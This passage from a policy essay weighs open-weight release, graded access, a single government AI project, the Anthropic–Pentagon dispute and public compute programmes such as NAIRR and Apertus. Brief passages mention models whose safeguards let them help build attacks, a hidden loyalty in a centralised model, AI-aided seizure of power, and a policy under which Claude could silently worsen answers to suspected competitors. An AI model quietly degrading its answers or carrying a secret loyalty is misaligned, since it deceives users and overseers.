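But criminals can use GLM-5.2 too, and CAISI found that its safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. The model also helped only with the investigation, after other tools had detected the attack. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it has expert staff, its own hardware and a business built on hosting open models. A town council might not have known how to run GLM-5.2.

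A closed supplier could have solved the problem by recognising Hugging Face as a legitimate investigator. It would have had to do this check before the attack, because waiting for approval during an intrusion would have delayed the response. One incident cannot show whether open models protect more people than they harm.

### The biology trial

Biology has something closer to a direct measurement of marginal risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted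 five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference (P = 0.759). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

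The trial recorded only nine successes on the main outcome, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

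They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they chose afterwards. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most plausible, and a very large one for the average novice looks unlikely.

The developers' safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, were switched off, so the participants faced fewer obstacles than ordinary customers. This makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models. Even so, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. A model that answers more questions will not necessarily make amateurs more capable, so CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models does not by itself show that it would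 do so.

The trial does not settle what a determined attacker could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. It may understate the danger, because a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a novice. It may also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people work on the steps separately. The trial measured average performance, but if one success is enough, the most capable person in a thousand matters more than the average. The researchers consulted two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), on parts of the design, but neither had authority over it.

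### Making attacks do less damage

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour social resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse of AI instead of relying on restricted access to prevent it. A bank can require a second confirmation for large transfers, and a hospital can keep offline copies of its records and practise working without computers. These measures help whether the attacker has an open-weight model, a stolen closed model or no AI at all. They also don't put a small group in charge of who may use AI, so resilience is the remedy that fits best with the case for wide access.

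Resilience works well when the damage can be repaired, as when a hospital restores its records within a day of an attack. It works less well against a fast-spreading disease, because deaths cannot be reversed. It also costs money that the weakest targets, such as town councils, do not have, and the company that publishes a model does not pay for their backups. A government that relied on resilience would have to fund it before the attacks came, and the benefits would be hard to see if it succeeded.

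### Using the lag

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences against it. AISI makes a similar point about the four-to-seven-month lag it measured for hacking.

The protection such a head start gives depends on how quickly people act. Suppose that once a repair is available, half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every 30 days. The table shows the share still vulnerable when a comparable open-weight model appears.

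| Head start | Repair available at once | Repair takes 30 days to find and write |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 78% | 100% |
| 30 days | 50% | 100% |
| 120 days | 6% | 13% |
| 210 days | 0.8% | 1.6% |

On these assumptions, a four-month lag is valuable, but a lag of a few weeks is almost useless. In practice, some machines never receive an update, and a maintainer who suddenly gets a thousand reports cannot fix everything in a month. The lag also helps only if defenders are among those with early access.

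Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with comparable results on some tests, existed before the end of August. The restriction therefore gave defenders a lag of between four and five months. That would be far too short for biology if Amodei is right that defence takes years, so the lag is a much stronger argument for wide access to models that are good at hacking than for wide access to models that could help to make a pandemic.

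### Graded access

Instead of choosing between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it secret, a developer can give different users different levels of access according to risk and identity. A full version of graded access would have five steps:

1. **Testing.** The developer and independent testers measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, and how easily someone can get round them.
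2. **Defenders first.** The people who maintain important software, or who would respond to an outbreak, get the full model and time to act on what they find.
3. **Verified users.** Security companies, laboratories and others prove who they are and why they need the dangerous abilities. The developer keeps records and can end their access.
4. **General use.** Everyone gets the model through an API, with the dangerous abilities blocked and safeguards that the developer can improve.
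5. **Possible release of the weights.** The developer publishes them if defenders have had enough time, or if comparable models are already so widespread that the marginal risk is small.

Publishing the weights comes last because it is the only step that nobody can reverse. A model with serious biological abilities might never reach that step. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, which might let developers publish the weights of more models.

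Z.ai followed a faster version of this sequence. It gave selected security partners access first and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users (KrASIA). But it published the weights 11 days after announcing the model. After that, the earlier limits had little effect, because anyone could run a copy without them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for lasting access to their models that are best at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

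Much of the case for wide access holds despite these limits. A journalist searching leaked documents or an auditor checking accounts does not need a model that can attack a browser. But abilities overlap, because a model good at repairing software has to identify what is wrong with it. A developer that blocks every dangerous request will therefore also block some work that makes people safer, as Hugging Face discovered.

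The main drawback of graded access is that someone must decide whom to trust, and will make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people apply for verified access and 100 of them are criminals. A screening process that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants would admit 10 criminals and turn away 4,995 honest people. Ten criminals with a better tool might be acceptable for software, where tens of thousands of defenders would also be better equipped, but could be far too many for biology.

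Whoever decides who gets access also gains power and may favour friends, as critics of the secret trusted-partner list feared in 2026. Letting several independent bodies verify users would reduce that danger, but would also give criminals more places to apply. A small security firm in Nairobi may be as trustworthy as any Glasswing partner but know nobody who can vouch for it.

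## Would one government project be safer than many competing developers?

Under graded access, somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a government is the obvious candidate. Some people would go further and have a state build frontier AI in a single, well-guarded project, because they think it will soon be too dangerous to leave to competing companies. Others expect governments to take over frontier AI whether or not that makes anyone safer.

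### Five roles for the state

A state can have a lot of influence over frontier AI without owning any of it.

| Role | What the state can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buy what a developer sells on agreed terms, or go elsewhere | The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million |
| Regulator | Set rules for developers and block a release | The directive that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 |
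| Holder of privileged access | Use models before the public does, or in versions the public cannot have | Up to 30 days' early access under Executive Order 14409 |
| Funder | Decide which projects go ahead, and attach conditions to the money | French support for the language model BLOOM |
| Owner | Decide what to train, what the model refuses and who may use it | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

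One state can play several of these roles at once. In 2026 the US government bought from the leading American developers, restricted some of their models and sought early access to others, while private investors owned the companies and covered most of their costs.

A government can also get much of an owner's power without buying a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the United States might do this with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government reserved nearly all suitable computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own every AI company.

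### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would end up "at the helm" and the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). According to the summary *AGI as National Security*, he had in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed, not literal nationalisation.

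His main reason was security. A spy who copied the weights of a system that could do AI research would gain the results of years of work. He thought the methods for building such a system would help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. In his view, American laboratories protected the weights and the methods about as well as an ordinary start-up would. He also thought that no government would leave a technology of decisive military value to private firms, and that the computing clusters would become so expensive that Congress would have to help pay for them.

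*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument more bluntly, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily check this. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

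*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that governments rarely take over technologies just because armies need them. Tanks and missiles depend on steel, electricity and computers, which states mostly buy from private producers. The comparison is helpful because AI, like electricity and unlike the atomic bomb, has millions of civilian customers. But it doesn't answer the security argument, because an AI model can be stolen by copying a file and an electricity industry can't.

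By early December 2026 no merger had happened. The cost argument for merging had held up worst, since private investors were still financing data centres on a scale few governments could match. The security argument looked stronger. Anthropic's own checks had found more than 18,000 security problems needing attention, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that the company had moved over 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

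On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). So far it is a task force led by four officials who also run or help run other agencies, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government (Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*).

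That report is due around the start of February 2027, and Aschenbrenner's deadline is later. He was right that the state would become much more involved, but so far its influence has grown through purchasing, regulation and early access, while ownership has stayed private.

### Racing, theft and slowing down

The strongest reason to merge developers is Bostrom's worry that close competition leaves less time for safety work. Dario Amodei said in November 2026 that the leading American companies were only a few months apart, while their lead over Chinese developers was usually six to twelve months. If the American companies were three months apart, the leader could pause for about three months without losing its lead. A merged American project with the same lead over China could pause for six to twelve months.

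A government running a single project might not want to slow down. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump has argued that slowing down could give Chinese firms an advantage. A government that thought this way could use its longer lead for military purposes instead of safety tests. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) also find that China might give up the race if pooled resources let the United States pull far ahead, or it might respond to an American national project by starting a larger one of its own.

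A single project might protect its weights better because spies would have fewer places to attack. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one developer. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. With one equally well-protected project, it is 10%. But spies would concentrate their efforts on that project, and a successful thief would find every developer's best methods there. If the project's annual risk rose to 41%, merging would not have made theft any less likely. The project might also employ as many people as the separate companies did, giving a foreign agency just as many possible recruits.

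The government could instead help several companies protect themselves. Supporters and opponents of a merger disagree on several main points, one of which is whether the government could do this well for three or four developers, and not just for one.

Coordinating a slowdown is easier with fewer developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise to pause. The chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. In practice, large groups are even less reliable, because one company that breaks a pause gives the others a reason to break it too.

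Amodei's proposals depend on the number of developers staying small. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A hundred developers would need a treaty or a law to reach the kind of agreement that two chief executives can make publicly within days.

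On 30 November Amodei went further and delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Fraza reports. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the lead over China that he described, and a larger share of any lead over American rivals. He also proposed that a developer wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. This wait would matter more as progress accelerates. It would add little to a six-month cycle between models, but if AI shortened the cycle to one month, the wait would lengthen it by almost half.

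This delay shows that a company can slow down, at least for a few weeks, without a government taking it over, but not that other companies will follow. Letting many more people train frontier models would also make a slowdown harder to coordinate, since each new developer would have to agree to it.

### What a single project would put at risk

In a rough research note published by Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse overall. They tentatively guess that it would be worse, because it would increase the risk of concentrated power. They also say a merged project could suffer from bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. Someone who wants slower AI development might welcome that.

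A single project would remove the restraints that come from having several developers. Customers could not switch to a competitor, and no other organisation would have a model good enough to investigate the project. Researchers who objected to its plans could resign, but they would have no rival laboratory to join, and secrecy rules might stop them from explaining why they left.

The project would also be a single point of failure, because any hidden flaw or loyalty in its model would affect everyone who used it. Nobody could compare the model's answers with those of an equally capable model that other people had trained. Several developers can make the same mistake, especially if they copy one another's methods or distil one another's models, but their models are less likely to share a secret loyalty.

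A single project would also make it easier to seize a country with the help of AI, because someone would have to capture only one organisation, perhaps by getting appointed as its director. Elections would have higher stakes too, because the winner would control the country's most capable AI as well as its government. A president who expected to lose would have more reason to refuse to leave office.

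Private companies also pose a danger. If one pulled far ahead of the others, its chief executive might answer to a board that the founder had chosen, whereas a parliament could at least cut a public project's budget and hold hearings. A well-designed public project could therefore be safer than a private monopoly. Several companies may be safer than either if each is too weak to defy the state and too independent for the state to command, an independence that the Pentagon tested in 2026.

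### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The dispute is unusually well documented because Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had to establish what each side had done. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

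In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The two sides therefore disagreed less about the Pentagon's present plans than about who would decide how Claude could be used.

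On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

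Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even for non-military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law aimed at hostile saboteurs. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. In an earlier order, Lin had said that if the concern was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

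The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, as The National Law Review explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, however good the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

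There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, which is that an army has to know its equipment will work, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the San Francisco ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

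Anthropic's refusal was only a limited check on the state because the Pentagon had other suppliers. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A refusal restrains a government much more if the other suppliers insist on the same terms. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). It is unclear how these clauses fit with Hegseth's January instruction that every Pentagon contract for AI services should allow any lawful use.

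The refusal did make the dispute public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers all filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If one government project had employed all the researchers, their objections could have been confined to a classified memo and the objectors transferred to another department.

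Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the judges noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A developer that depended on the state for most of its money could hardly have refused, so a government that becomes the main funder of frontier AI may be able to silence developers without owning them. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that private ownership protects a developer's independence only as far as the law and the courts allow.

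The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

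Other parts of the government remained Anthropic's customers. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service. Some organisations that had tried earlier versions reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, although Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

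### Designs in between

Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on good versions of both arrangements instead of trying to make a single project more likely. One possibility is to keep a few developers and put outside evaluators inside each of them. Evaluators who could test unreleased models might notice an executive using one for a private plot, which no member of the public could do. To be effective, they would need to see the best internal model, know what staff used it for, and have the right to report to someone other than the company. They would also have a reason to be lenient if the company could cancel their contracts.

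With three or four developers, a promise to slow down is still fairly easy to monitor, and the others can challenge a government that falls out with one of them. But a small group can also cooperate against everybody else. Its members might agree to keep prices high or newcomers out, and call the agreement a safety measure.

Several countries could instead build frontier AI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable such a project would be and what its best version would look like. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively concludes that the idea is feasible and desirable, and includes a plain-English draft of a treaty. However, Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications and does not plan to continue most of it.

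A multinational project would be harder for one leader to capture, but how much harder depends on the voting rules. Suppose the United States had 52% of the votes and its partners shared the rest. If a simple majority could decide who gets access, the American president would control the project as fully as he would control a national one. If access decisions needed two-thirds, the United States would have to persuade partners holding at least another 15%, though it could still block any decision alone.

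Votes also matter less than physical control of the data centres. If they were all in Texas, American soldiers could occupy them, whatever the treaty said. The members could reduce that danger by keeping copies of the weights and enough computing power in several countries, but each additional site would give thieves another target. A Western consortium would not end the race with China either. Cybernews reported that Trump said in September he did not want to govern AI with Xi Jinping.

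In the remaining design, one project would do all the frontier training, then sell access through many companies or publish the weights after a delay. The satellite navigation system GPS is a partial precedent, since it combines central development with very wide use. The American military built it and still runs it, and anyone in the world with a receiver can use it free of charge.

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one, and the European Union later built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the US government. A central AI project could likewise keep its best model for itself, give the public a weaker one and withdraw even that in a crisis. Parliament could pass a law requiring the project to release each model within six months and to give courts and auditors the version its own staff use. But officials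 would be most tempted to suspend such a law in an emergency, when outside scrutiny would matter most.

Published weights would let users keep the models they already had, but if the project stopped publishing, no other developer could train the next one.

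## Can governments fund computing power and models for public use?

A government can widen access to AI without running its own frontier project. It can pay for computing time and share it among universities and small firms, or pay a team to train a model that anyone may use.

Free computing power helps researchers who have the skill to test or adapt an open-weight model or train a small one, but they have to stop when their allocation runs out. A public model can also help people with no technical skill, as long as somebody hosts it. If its developers publish the weights, no later government can take them back.

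Governments can provide public compute on machines they own, as Britain does, or through computing time that companies donate, which is an important part of the American programme. India subsidises the hourly price of chips in private data centres. The European Union plans to commit to buying time in data centres that companies have yet to build.

### The main programmes in late 2026

| Programme | Public money | Working capacity | Promised | Who may use it | How they get it |
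|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for operations, none of it for buying chips | Time on government, university and company machines | A permanent programme with one national portal | Researchers, educators and students in the United States | Apply by project |
| California's CalCompute | None yet | None | A design, due by 1 January 2027 | Not decided | Not decided |
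| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, including other supercomputers | Some of 19 sites; the largest has 25,000 processors | The remaining sites | European researchers, public bodies and companies, especially small ones | Apply by project |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, of which €1 billion is available | None | Up to seven much larger sites | Public and private users in participating countries | Use time that governments have bought, or pay the operator |
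| UK AI Research Resource | About £300 million for the first machines, over £1 billion for expansion | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge | Twenty times the capacity by 2030 | British researchers and small firms | Apply by project, free of charge |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, including other AI projects | About 38,000 chips on offer by late 2025 | 20,000 more, announced in February 2026 | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Apply through a portal; the state pays up to 40% of the price |

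The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has reached many researchers and educators with little money of its own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024, and GovExec (2026) reports that the NSF is now making it permanent. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. A new $35 million award pays the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the portal, train users and coordinate suppliers. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the award does not cover buying infrastructure. The supply of chips therefore depends on other budgets and on more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

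California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, Senate Bill 53, provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if possible within the University of California. According to the text published by CounselStack, this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed a consortium itself, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. Because the law lets legislative leaders appoint some of the consortium's members, it is unclear how much weight the legislature will give this group's report. In June the state also negotiated a 50% discount on Claude for its agencies, which puts them on the lowest level of the ladder of access.

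### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025 and expected to choose the sites by the end of that year. The competition, run by the joint European body EuroHPC JU, opened only in July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes how the EU and its member states act as an "anchor customer", buying computing time in advance so that private investors will risk more than €20 billion.

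The EU would pay up to €500 million towards each of four smaller sites and up to €1 billion towards each of three larger ones. National governments would match that, bringing public support to as much as €10 billion. According to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, the Commission had originally planned €20 billion.

Bids for the AI gigafactories were due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had postponed the deadline after receiving none. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids alone is weak evidence that they weren't interested. According to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states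 had asked for more time to arrange their finances. She said the Commission had expected four or five candidates in an earlier call for expressions of interest and received 77 proposals.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets bid deadlines of 3 December 2026 for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. Operators then have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to open, so a site contracted in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028.

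Some bidders doubt that they will find customers. Three participants told the news site Reporter that enthusiasm was turning into scepticism, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The rules call for an equal split of computing power between training and running models, but industry experts estimate that demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running them. Most of the EU's share also depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have not yet agreed.

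### A public programme in private-cluster hours

A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. In one of the larger known gifts to NAIRR, the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips (NSF announced it during the pilot). xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, most of them H100s or a slightly improved version. It could supply the same million chip-hours in

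1,000,000 / 200,000 = 5 hours

NAIRR also has other partners and uses government supercomputers, so its total is much larger. But even if NAIRR supplied a hundred times as much every year, Colossus could match that in three weeks. Europe's largest AI factory, with 25,000 processors, can provide at most 219 million chip-hours a year, which Colossus could supply in 46 days if the chips were equally fast.

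Sharing leaves each team with a small share of the computing time. Divided equally among 900 teams, the million hours would give each about 1,100. A team running Kimi K3 on 20 H100s, the minimum needed to hold its weights, would use up its share in 55 hours. The same share would last much longer with a smaller model that needs fewer GPUs. At the University of Utah, doctoral students used a NAIRR machine to test whether compressed language models, which cost less to run, remain accurate and trustworthy (NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*).

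NAIRR can therefore help people adapt and study models and hold their weights, but it cannot give each team enough computing power to run many copies. The gigafactories could, because EuroHPC JU requires each one to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the leading AI factories, or up to about 100,000.

Training a frontier model there would be much harder. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, running at 40% of their maximum speed. A training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Epoch AI considered enough for a frontier model in late 2025, would occupy the whole site for about 14 months. If the operator reserved half the chips for running models, training would take more than two years. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the model would be far behind the frontier when it was finished.

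### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a model as a public good. In September 2025 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, using about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages.

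By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the larger version needed

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developers estimate this at about six million chip-hours, or 30 hours of running Colossus. At $3 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $18 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed attempts.

Unusually, Apertus's developers published the training code, the methods for assembling the training text and intermediate versions of the model as well as the weights, under a licence that permits commercial use. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. With that recipe, an outsider can search the training text for benchmark answers, or check how much of it came from one government's websites, instead of having to guess from the weights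 alone.

Its performance was respectable but well short of the frontier. In the developers' own tests of general language understanding, the larger version did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was then 14 months old. It was weaker in mathematics and programming. A shortage of compute cannot fully explain the gap, because Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used slightly less compute for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than five months later and scored close to GPT-5.

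The Swiss team had chosen a harder task. It left out text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, and about 40% of the text it used was in languages other than English. Moonshot had a more efficient design and put more effort into the later stages of training. That takes experience, which is harder for public funders to buy than chips. Moonshot's model may also have learned from Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges.

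People can use Apertus through Swisscom, the state-controlled telephone company, through a non-profit service called Public AI, or on their own machines. For most ordinary tasks, it competes with Chinese models that are also free to download and considerably better. Its advantages matter more to a Swiss court that must know what data a model was trained on, or to speakers of Romansh, a language of the Swiss Alps that few companies would profit from serving.

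Publishing a model does not ensure that people can use it. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a difficulty with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the complexity of deployment. A city council may need an engineer more than another model. NAIRR's new centre will offer training and technical help, and the CalCompute law calls for both a cloud platform and staff to support users.

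### Fewer, larger projects

The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, a campaign that began in 2025, argues that governments should concentrate their support. It wants companies, philanthropists and federal agencies to fund several American laboratories, each equipped with at least 10,000 leading chips and instructed to publish its models. It calls NAIRR important but says that splitting the money among many small projects will not produce a leading model.

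The campaign's main concern is competition with China. In 2025 it counted at least five Chinese laboratories with open models as good as or better than the best American one. By November about 20 laboratories in each country were releasing good models, but the American models tended to be smaller and have more restrictive licences. A strong open model built for national prestige would still be just as useful to someone who feared domination by a few companies.

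Public computing power is more likely to produce advanced models if it is concentrated in a few teams. If one team had received all of Voltage Park's million chip-hours, it could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the compute behind Kimi K2.5. A team with 10,000 H100s for a year could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶, roughly twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, though experiments would use much of it. At $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $260 million a year. Five such laboratories would cost $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of what the US government spends on research and development.

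But a concentrated project can also fall short. Apertus used 4,096 chips at once, and a larger cluster alone would not have made it as good as K2.5. The ATOM Project accepts that talent matters and says that leading models usually come from teams of fifty to a few hundred people. The best of them can earn far more at a closed company. The campaign's figures also date from 2025, and 10,000 H100s are a smaller share of what a leading developer uses today than they were then.

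India gives most users of its subsidised chips modest amounts, but in 2025 it also reserved 4,096 H100s for one start-up, Sarvam, to train a model for Indian languages. Small allocations are better for teaching students or having many independent groups look for faults in a model, since no single group needs to match frontier developers for that work. A government that wants a strong new model has to give large allocations to a few teams, which leaves less for everyone else.

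Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a broader proposal in July 2026. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a research commons that would bring together leading scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, technical support and access to the best existing models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. He wants researchers to be able to do frontier research without joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

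Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and does not call for openness regardless of the risks. He complains that private companies now decide who may do which research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to decide.

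He concedes that even a well-funded commons will not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. He hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. This is possible, but the companies could use any published idea on far larger clusters, so new discoveries might not narrow the gap.

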